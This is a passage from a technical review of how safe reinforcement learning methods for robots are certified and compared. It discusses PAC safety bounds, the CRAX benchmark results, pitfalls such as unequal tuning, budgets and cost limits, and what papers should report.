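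Other certificates cover only the next step. *PAC One-Step Safety Certification for Black-Box Discrete-Time Stochastic Systems* (2025) fits a barrier function with m adjustable coefficients to sampled transitions. If the fit succeeds, then with confidence 1 − δ, at least a fraction 1 − α₁ of states have a chance of at least 1 − α₂ of being followed by a safe state. The required number of samples is

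N ≥ (2 / (α₁α₂)) × (ln(1/δ) + m + 1)

With m = 10 and the other three values at 5%, this is about 11,200 samples. A 5% risk at each step soon adds up, so the result gives only a weak guarantee for whole episodes. *PAC Finite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Disturbance Distributions* (2026) therefore also derives guarantees over k steps.

A limit measured for one policy normally becomes invalid as soon as training changes that policy. Cloete, Vertovec and Abate (2025), in *SPoRt*, extend it to new policies that stay close to the old one. Their method has four steps:

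1. Run a safe base policy many times and calculate an upper limit ε on its violation probability.
2. Choose a number α of at least 1.
3. Restrict the new policy so that, in every state, no action is more than α times as likely as under the base policy. (For continuous actions, this applies to the probability density.)
4. Multiply ε by α^T, where T is the maximum number of steps in an episode.

The last step holds because the probability of any path grows by at most a factor of α per time step, so the probabilities of all the paths that end in a violation add up to at most εα^T. This assumes that the starting states and the environment's responses to actions stay the same, that the runs of the base policy are independent, and that both policies choose their actions with some randomness.

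In the experiment, a simulated robot had to reach a goal in time without touching a hazard. Around 10,000 runs of the base policy gave an upper limit of 0.9% on its violation rate at a confidence of 99.99999%, which corresponds to about 45 violations. With episodes of 21 steps (T = 21) and α = 1.12, the limit for the new policy was about 10%, while the average successful episode became only 2.1% shorter. Once α reached about 1.25, the limit was 100% and therefore useless. With episodes of 100 steps, α would have to stay below about 1.025 to keep the limit at 10%. To reduce the number of steps per episode, Cloete and colleagues made the robot act ten times less often than the simulator's default.

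They then ran 1,000 test episodes for each value of α and calculated new limits directly from the results. These limits stayed at around 2.5% up to α = 1.25. For policies trained under the restriction, they were still about 2.5% at α = 100, far beyond the point where the advance guarantee became useless. At that setting, a policy trained without regard to the hazard and restricted only afterwards had a much higher violation rate.

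The new policies' limit of 2.5% doesn't mean that they were less safe than the base policy, whose limit was 0.9%. At α = 1, the tested policy is the base policy, and its limit was also around 2.5% because it came from 1,000 episodes instead of 10,000. If Cloete and colleagues used the same confidence level for both, 2.5% corresponds to only three or four violations in 1,000 episodes.

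## How comparisons between methods go wrong

Two safety rates can both be accurate and still mislead about which method is safer. One method may have trained for longer, started with more knowledge, or taken unsafe actions in a phase that the researchers didn't count. Even without these differences, the result can depend on how the researchers tuned the methods and which rule they used to rank them.

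### The CRAX benchmark

Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026), in *CRAX*, ran enough training to make several of these problems visible. CRAX is a set of simulated tasks that runs on a graphics processor, at 25 to 180 times the peak speed of the most widely used earlier suite. The full evaluation took two weeks on one processor, instead of close to a year. There are eight tasks, each with three levels of difficulty:

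- Point Goal and Point Push: a small rolling robot drives to goals, or pushes a block to them, among hazards.
- Point Circle: the same robot circles a point at a set radius without leaving a boundary.
- Humanoid Velocity and Humanoid Height: a two-legged robot moves forward below a speed limit, or under a low ceiling.
- Walker Pathway: a simpler two-legged robot walks along a path without stepping into hazard zones.
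- Spider Lift: a six-legged robot walks while keeping certain feet off the ground.
- Reacher Reach: an arm with two links reaches for a target without crossing hazard zones.

Plain PPO, which ignores costs, was the baseline for seven safe methods. PPOCost subtracts the cost from the reward at a fixed weight, while PPOLag and PPOPID adjust that weight during training. PPOSauté adds the amount left of the cost limit to the policy's input. P3O raises a penalty while the cost is too high, FOCOPS restricts how far each update can move the policy, and CRPO switches between updates that raise the reward and ones that lower the cost. Most of these methods date from 2019 to 2022, but the results are from June 2026.

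Each method trained for 500 million steps with ten seeds on every task and level. A method counted as safe on a task if its average cost per episode was below 25, and the safe method with the highest reward won the task.

| Method | Safe at Level 1 | Safe at Level 2 | Safe at Level 3 | Wins, all levels | Safe at Level 1 without Height and Pathway |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 2 of 8 | 1 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 2 | 0 of 6 |
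| PPOCost | 7 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 5 |
| PPOLag | 7 | 8 | 8 | 2 | 5 |
| PPOPID | 8 | 4 | 7 | 1 | 6 |
| PPOSauté | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| P3O | 5 | 6 | 6 | 8 | 3 |
| FOCOPS | 6 | 7 | 7 | 6 | 4 |
| CRPO | 6 | 5 | 3 | 3 | 4 |

These figures are counts of tasks. The published averages can't be converted into a share of safe actions because several tasks use graded costs.

No method was best everywhere. PPOLag was the most reliable at staying within the limit but usually earned little reward, and P3O and FOCOPS had the most wins. A simple count of passes doesn't show how close the failures were. PPOPID failed four tasks at Level 2, but its highest cost there was 26.5. On Point Push, one of those four tasks, PPOPID's cost was 25.2 and PPOSauté's was 279.7, yet each counts as one failure.

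A method's final cost doesn't show how far it exceeded the limit during training. Tomilin and colleagues calculated the average excess over training at Level 1 for PPOLag, PPOPID, P3O and FOCOPS. On Humanoid Velocity, where the limit was 25, all four finished within it, with costs from 3.1 to 19.3, though two other methods, CRPO and PPOSauté, did not. Only FOCOPS stayed within the limit throughout training, and it barely learned to move, with a reward of 228 against PPOLag's 2,443. P3O exceeded the limit by an average of more than 25 over the whole of training. It also had the largest excess of the four on every task where any of them exceeded the limit, except Point Circle.

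Because the simulator is fast, Tomilin and colleagues could also check how many seeds such a comparison needs. They ran 20 seeds of every method at Level 1 and calculated how wide the 95% interval around a final score would be with fewer. On average, the interval was plus or minus about 90% of the mean with two seeds, 40% with three and 22% with five. With ten seeds, it was about 5% on the easiest tasks and 30% on the hardest. It was still about 30% on the hardest tasks with 20 seeds, because a run occasionally failed to learn a useful policy.

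Results from three seeds can also look more precise than they are. On Reacher Reach and Point Push, the interval was narrower with three seeds than with 20 because the first three runs happened to agree. A reader could not have known this from those three results alone.

### Unequal budgets

A method that trains for more steps than the others has more chances to improve its policy, and its early mistakes make up a smaller share of its actions during training. Giving every method the same number of steps removes this advantage, but the ranking can still depend on how many steps that is. In CRAX, P3O learned faster than PPOLag and PPOPID on five of the eight Level 1 tasks, so shorter training would tend to favour it.

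*Constrained Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Representations* (Girstl, Mattick and Mutschler, 2026) compares methods after 500,000 training steps in small simulated mazes. The paper's method, SafeDSR, separately learns where a policy is likely to go and how unsafe those places are. In a maze with two rooms, only SafeDSR reached the goal safely in more than 60% of episodes. SafeDQN, a simpler related method, did far worse at that point but improved a lot with more training. Five times as many steps hardly helped the other methods. The size of SafeDSR's lead over SafeDQN therefore depends on how long the methods are trained.

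Methods trained for the same number of steps can also use different amounts of computation. When Tomilin and colleagues compared PPO with SAC, which reuses recorded steps, SAC trained on each step about 16 times and took 41 minutes for a run that PPO finished in 13. Comparing methods at equal steps is right when each step can damage a real machine, but in a simulator, computing time may matter more.

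The best remedy is to plot return and unsafe steps against training steps, so that readers can compare methods after as many steps as they can run. On a real humanoid, 500 million steps at CRAX's rate of one step every 0.015 seconds would take 87 days of continuous running. A ranking after that many steps is weak evidence about which method would be best after an afternoon of training.

### Unequal tuning

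Authors tend to put more work into choosing the settings of their own learning algorithm than those of the methods they compare it with. Girstl and colleagues acknowledge that they tuned SafeDSR and adapted SafeDQN accordingly but ran the other methods with default settings, so those may have underperformed.

A single setting can reverse a ranking. PPO and the methods built on it have a clip setting, which limits how much one update can change the probability of an action. CRAX's main results use a clip of 0.3, from defaults that were meant for robots without safety constraints. Tomilin and colleagues then tried other values on Point Push at Level 1, with three seeds and 300 million steps:

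| Method | Reward with a clip of 0.3 | Reward with a clip of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| PPOLag | 25.3 | 81.2 |
| PPOPID | 31.4 | 81.4 |
| P3O | 34.0 | 82.1 |
| FOCOPS (has no clip) | 50.3 | 50.3 |

FOCOPS ranked clearly first with the original setting but clearly last with the new one. It also had room for improvement, but the best reward in any test of its own settings was 71.2, after 500 million steps. Its win on this task in the main results is therefore doubtful.

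All four methods had costs between 24.2 and 25.9 in this comparison. Tuning generally affected the reward of PPOLag, PPOPID and FOCOPS much more than their cost. But one setting of PPOSauté determined whether it exceeded the limit, with costs of 84 to 102, or stayed within it and earned very little reward on most tasks.

To make a comparison fair, researchers can give every method the same number of tuning runs and publish the results for all settings tried.

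### Different limits and labels

A lower cost limit can allow a larger share of unsafe steps when episodes are shorter. Girstl and colleagues use a limit of 5, and CRAX uses 25. But a good policy finishes Girstl's mazes in fewer than 100 steps, so 5 unsafe steps are more than 5% of its episode, while 25 are 2.5% of a 1,000-step episode.

The same problem occurs within CRAX, because its episodes have different lengths. A limit of 25 allows an average cost of 0.125 per step in Reacher Reach, where episodes last 200 steps, but only 0.0125 in Humanoid Velocity, where they last up to 2,000. The units also differ, because a step over the speed limit has a fixed cost, whereas the cost of rising above the ceiling grows with the height.

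Changing the limit also changes the reward. Tomilin and colleagues trained PPOLag with limits of 15, 25 and 35. Tightening the limit from 25 to 15 reduced the reward by much more than loosening it to 35 increased it. If two papers use different limits, the one with the looser limit can report a higher reward even if its method is no better.

Two papers can use the same task name for different tests. *Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) took the Point and Car robots and the Goal, Button and Push tasks from Safety Gym, but changed the robots' physical parameters to stop them from oscillating. CRAX also has Goal and Push tasks, but with denser hazards, and Tomilin and colleagues warn that its scores are not comparable with published Safety-Gymnasium results.

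They did match one task closely, in which a four-legged robot must stay below 2.62 m/s. They trained PPO-Lagrangian on both versions for two million steps with ten seeds. In both, the final rewards were around 3,000 and the costs settled around the limit. But the robot in CRAX reached its final reward after about 1.0 million steps, compared with 1.9 million in the other version, and it overshot the limit less during training. The two programs compute contacts differently and use different implementations of PPO. A training-time share seems more sensitive to such details than a final score, so copying another method's training-time share from a different paper is risky. It is safer to rerun that method in the same simulator, with the same labels and the same limit.

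### Controllers that do nothing

A robot that never moves can have a safe-action share of 100%. The results for Spider Lift at Level 3, where the robot may walk on only two of its six feet, come close to this:

| Method | Reward | Cost per episode |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 15.6 | 135.9 |
| PPOLag, PPOPID, FOCOPS, CRPO | 0.0 | 1.1 to 1.6 |
| P3O | 0.1 | 1.4 |

All five methods with almost no reward count as safe, and one of P3O's eight wins is for a reward of 0.1. The scores don't show what the robots did. They may have stood still, or they may have fallen immediately, which ends the episode and stops the cost from growing.

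Reporting the return next to the safety rate exposes such cases, if readers know what a good return would be. *SafeOR-Gym* (Ramanujam, Elyoumi and colleagues, 2025) tested eight algorithms on industrial planning problems, such as scheduling power plants and managing stocks, for which an ordinary optimisation program can calculate the best reward that respects every constraint. It counted the tasks on which each algorithm kept its cost within the limit, and those on which it also came within 35% of the best reward. TRPO-Lagrangian met the cost limit on five of eight tasks and both criteria on three, while P3O met the cost limit on three tasks and both criteria on none.

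When the optimum is unknown, the returns of an unconstrained learner and of a controller that does nothing are useful reference points. One can also count failure to do the job as a violation. For example, in one of the planning problems, a shortfall in the electricity supply adds to the cost, so building nothing is not safe.

### Violations left out of the count

Many methods have a preparatory phase, and papers often count safety violations only after it ends. *Learning to Recover for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Yuan and Ren, 2023) describes a method with three stages. First, a robot moves at random and learns to estimate how dangerous each action is. It then learns a recovery policy that leads away from danger. It learns its task only in the third stage, with the recovery policy taking over whenever an action looks too risky. The reported violations cover only the third stage,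 although the robot learns what a collision is from its random movements in the first. The unconstrained method in the comparison had no such preparation.

Training on top of an existing policy raises the same issue. On some of the hardest CRAX tasks, Tomilin and colleagues trained a policy with plain PPO for half of the steps, then with a safe method for the other half. On Walker Pathway, this produced better policies than training with the safe method from the start. On a real machine, however, the first 250 million steps would have been taken without regard for safety, and their violations should count toward the method's total.

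Tuning can take more steps than training. For each PPO-based method, the CRAX test of general settings covered 11 combinations with three seeds and 300 million steps per run, or 9.9 billion steps per task. The ten runs behind a published score total 5 billion steps. On a real machine, the unsafe steps taken during tuning would count too.

A simple remedy is to list the unsafe steps of each phase separately: logged data, pre-training, tuning, the main training run and tests.

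### Knowledge that rivals lack

If only one of two methods has a safety filter with an accurate model, the difference between their shares of safe actions during training reflects the value of the model as well as the quality of the learning method.

Researchers can separate these effects by giving every method the same knowledge or by removing the filter after training. Krasowski and colleagues did the first when they compared three kinds of filter using the same set of safe states. Wang and colleagues did the second with their recovery policy. Over ten test runs, the average cost was 15.8 for the unconstrained policy and 8.0 for the policy that had trained with the recovery policy. It was 4.3 and 5.8 for two versions with an extra reward for imitating recovery actions. All four earned similar task rewards, so the policies themselves had learned to be safer.

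A comparison can also be unfair if the methods receive different sensor data. In CRAX, the policies normally receive positions, speeds and distances as numbers. When Tomilin and colleagues gave four methods camera images instead, no method learned a useful policy on five of the eight tasks, not even PPO. On the other three, rewards fell and the safe methods no longer reliably stayed within the limit. A method that learns from images may look worse than one that receives exact distances, even if it is the better method.

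### Tasks that are safe for any method

Plain PPO ignores costs, yet it finished within the limit on Humanoid Height and Walker Pathway at Level 1, with costs of 20.2 and 15.0. The four methods with published training-time violations never exceeded the limit on either task. These tasks can't distinguish a safe method from an unsafe one, but including them raises every method's average. Excluding them lowers the share of Level 1 tasks on which PPO is safe from 25% to 0%, and PPOSauté's share from 38% to 17%. PPO even ranked first on Humanoid Height at Level 1 and Walker Pathway at Level 2.

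Scores relative to PPO are also unreliable on tasks where PPO stays within the cost limit. The violation score of Ray and colleagues divides a method's excess over the limit by PPO's excess, or by one millionth if PPO has none. On Humanoid Height, a method with a cost of 26, one above the limit, would therefore score 1,000,000 and dominate the average across tasks.

Researchers should therefore run an unconstrained learner on every task first. If it stays within the limit, they can lower the limit until the learner exceeds it, or keep the task as a test of reward only. Publishing each task's result next to the average also helps.

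### A reversal on a real machine

Suppose methods A and B both learn on a real machine for one million steps. During training, 99% of A's actions and 95% of B's are safe. In deployment after training, the shares are 99.9% for A and 99.95% for B. A would look safer in a paper that reports only the training share, and B would look safer in one that reports only the deployment share.

As in the earlier comparison of two methods, both phases count towards one total. A has 10,000 unsafe actions in training and B has 50,000. After N further steps, the totals are

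A: 10,000 + 0.001 N

B: 50,000 + 0.0005 N

They are equal when 0.0005 N = 40,000, so N = 80 million. At 10 Hz, that is 8 million seconds, or about 93 days of continuous use.

| Steps after training | Time at 10 Hz | Unsafe actions, A | Unsafe actions, B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 10,000 | 50,000 |
| 10 million | 12 days | 20,000 | 55,000 |
| 80 million | 93 days | 90,000 | 90,000 |
| 200 million | 231 days | 210,000 | 150,000 |

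The choice therefore depends on how often the operator retrains and how many machines use the finished policy, and neither share measures these. If the operator retrains from scratch every two months, B never catches up. If the operator copies the finished policy to 100 identical machines, B catches up in less than a day, because the training harm occurs only once.

Leaving violations out of the count can also change which method looks safer. If A had few unsafe actions in training because of a filter, and collecting data for that filter caused 40,000 more on the machine, then both methods enter use with a total of 50,000, and B has the lower total from the first day.

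The break-even point is very sensitive to the deployment shares. If B's share is really 99.91% instead of 99.95%, the point moves from 80 million steps to 400 million, or more than 15 months. In a test of 10,000 steps, a policy with a share of 99.91% would take 9 unsafe actions on average and one with 99.95% would take 5, but either policy could easily produce either count by chance. The calculation should therefore use an interval for each share and give the earliest and latest break-even points that fit the data.

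### Rules for ranking methods

When one method earns more reward and another is safer, ranking them requires deciding which matters more. Ray and colleagues rank every controller that meets the cost limit above every controller that doesn't. Among those that meet it after the same number of training steps, one dominates another if it is better on either return or training cost rate and at least as good on the other. Two such controllers remain unranked if one has the higher return and the other the lower training cost rate.

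Ramanujam and colleagues begin instead with the Pareto set, which consists of all methods that no other method beats on both reward and cost. To choose among these, they scale both quantities to lie between 0 and 1 and calculate

score = w × reward − (1 − w) × cost

for 101 values of the weight w from 0 to 1. The best method is the one with the highest score for the most weights.

The CRAX results for Point Goal at Level 3 show how much the rule matters. The Pareto set there contains FOCOPS, P3O and PPOLag. The last two columns apply the weighted score, first with all eight methods in the scaling and then without PPO, PPOCost and PPOSauté, whose costs were between 87.5 and 192.7:

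| Method | Reward | Cost | Reward / cost | Weights won, all methods | Weights won, without the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FOCOPS | 63.6 | 26.6 | 2.39 | 89 | 26 |
| P3O | 56.0 | 23.5 | 2.38 | 8 | 33 |
| PPOLag | 7.0 | 18.8 | 0.37 | 4 | 42 |

Ranking the methods on the constraint before reward puts P3O first and PPOLag second. FOCOPS ranks below PPOLag despite earning nine times the reward, because its cost is 1.6 over the limit of 25. The ranking also counts FOCOPS as failing the constraint just as plain PPO does, although PPO had a cost of 192.7. This is right if 25 is a hard legal or physical limit, but if somebody picked it as a round number, the ranking gives too much weight to a small difference that may be due to chance.

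With the weighted score, FOCOPS wins easily when the three high-cost methods are in the comparison, but PPOLag wins when they are left out, even though the results for FOCOPS and PPOLag are the same. This happens because the highest cost sets the top of the scale. When that cost is 192.7, the difference between 18.8 and 26.6 almost disappears. Ramanujam and colleagues note that their scaling can shrink large differences in violations and so favour methods with high rewards. A fixed scale, such as cost divided by the limit, would prevent other methods from affecting the result. Being in the Pareto set doesn't show that a method is safe either. In their study, SACPID was in the set on three tasks but met the cost limit on only one.

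FOCOPS and P3O have almost the same ratio of reward to cost. Wang and colleagues used two forms of this ratio for their recovery method. One divides the highest cumulative reward in training by the highest cumulative cost, and the other divides the averages. The version of their method with one of the two extra rewards came third of four methods on the first ratio, with 1.05, and first on the second, with 2.68. The highest reward and the highest cost may come from different moments in training, so the first ratio may not describe any single policy.

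A more basic flaw is that the ratio grows without limit as the cost approaches zero. In several CRAX tasks, a robot earns a small reward on every step for staying upright. A robot that stood still in a safe place would therefore have a positive reward, no cost and an infinite ratio. Adding a constant to the reward can also change the ranking of methods, although it makes no robot safer or more useful.

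Girstl and colleagues propose counting safe goals, which are episodes where the controller reaches the goal and keeps its cost within the limit. A controller that stands still scores zero, and there is no need to weigh reward against cost. In their one-room maze, over 80% of episodes were safe goals for two PID methods by the end of training, compared with about 70% for SafeDSR and SafeDQN.

The share of episodes in which a controller reaches the goal safely suits tasks with a clear goal, but it treats all failures alike. If two controllers each reach 70%, one may stop short of the goal in the remaining episodes while the other spends hundreds of steps in a forbidden zone. The total number of safe goals also rewards speed. In 500,000 steps, a controller that needs 50 steps per episode completes 10,000 episodes. If half of them are safe, it has 5,000 safe goals, the same as a controller that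 takes 100 steps per episode and is safe every time. Their rates per episode still differ, at 50% and 100%.

None of these rules can replace the underlying numbers. Constraint-first ranking seems the most sensible default when the limit is justified, as long as the comparison reports the cost with an interval and shows near misses.

### What a paper has to report

Papers also need to make clear which policy each number describes. Ramanujam and colleagues compared costs at the end of training with costs in separate tests and found large gaps for P3O on four of eight tasks. CRAX describes its final scores in one place as averages over 128 evaluation episodes and in another as sums from training episodes, so it is unclear whether the scores include exploration.

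Counts are more useful than percentages, because readers can calculate any of the rates from them. To make its safety rates comparable with others, a paper needs to give:

- the rule that labels an action unsafe, with its thresholds, and the size of the cost if it isn't always 0 or 1;
- the number of unsafe steps and of all steps, separately for training and for the finished policy;
- the number of episodes with a violation, the length of episodes, what ends them, and the number of steps per second;
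- the cost limit, and the return together with that of an unconstrained learner and of a controller that does nothing;
- the training budget in steps, and the unsafe steps in logged data, pre-training and tuning;
- for a method with a filter, the safe shares of proposed and executed actions, the intervention rate, and the model or data that the filter received;
- the settings tried for each method, including the rivals;
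- how the authors chose the tested checkpoint, whether exploration noise was on, and which starting states they used;
- the number of seeds, the number of test episodes per seed, and the result of every seed on every task.
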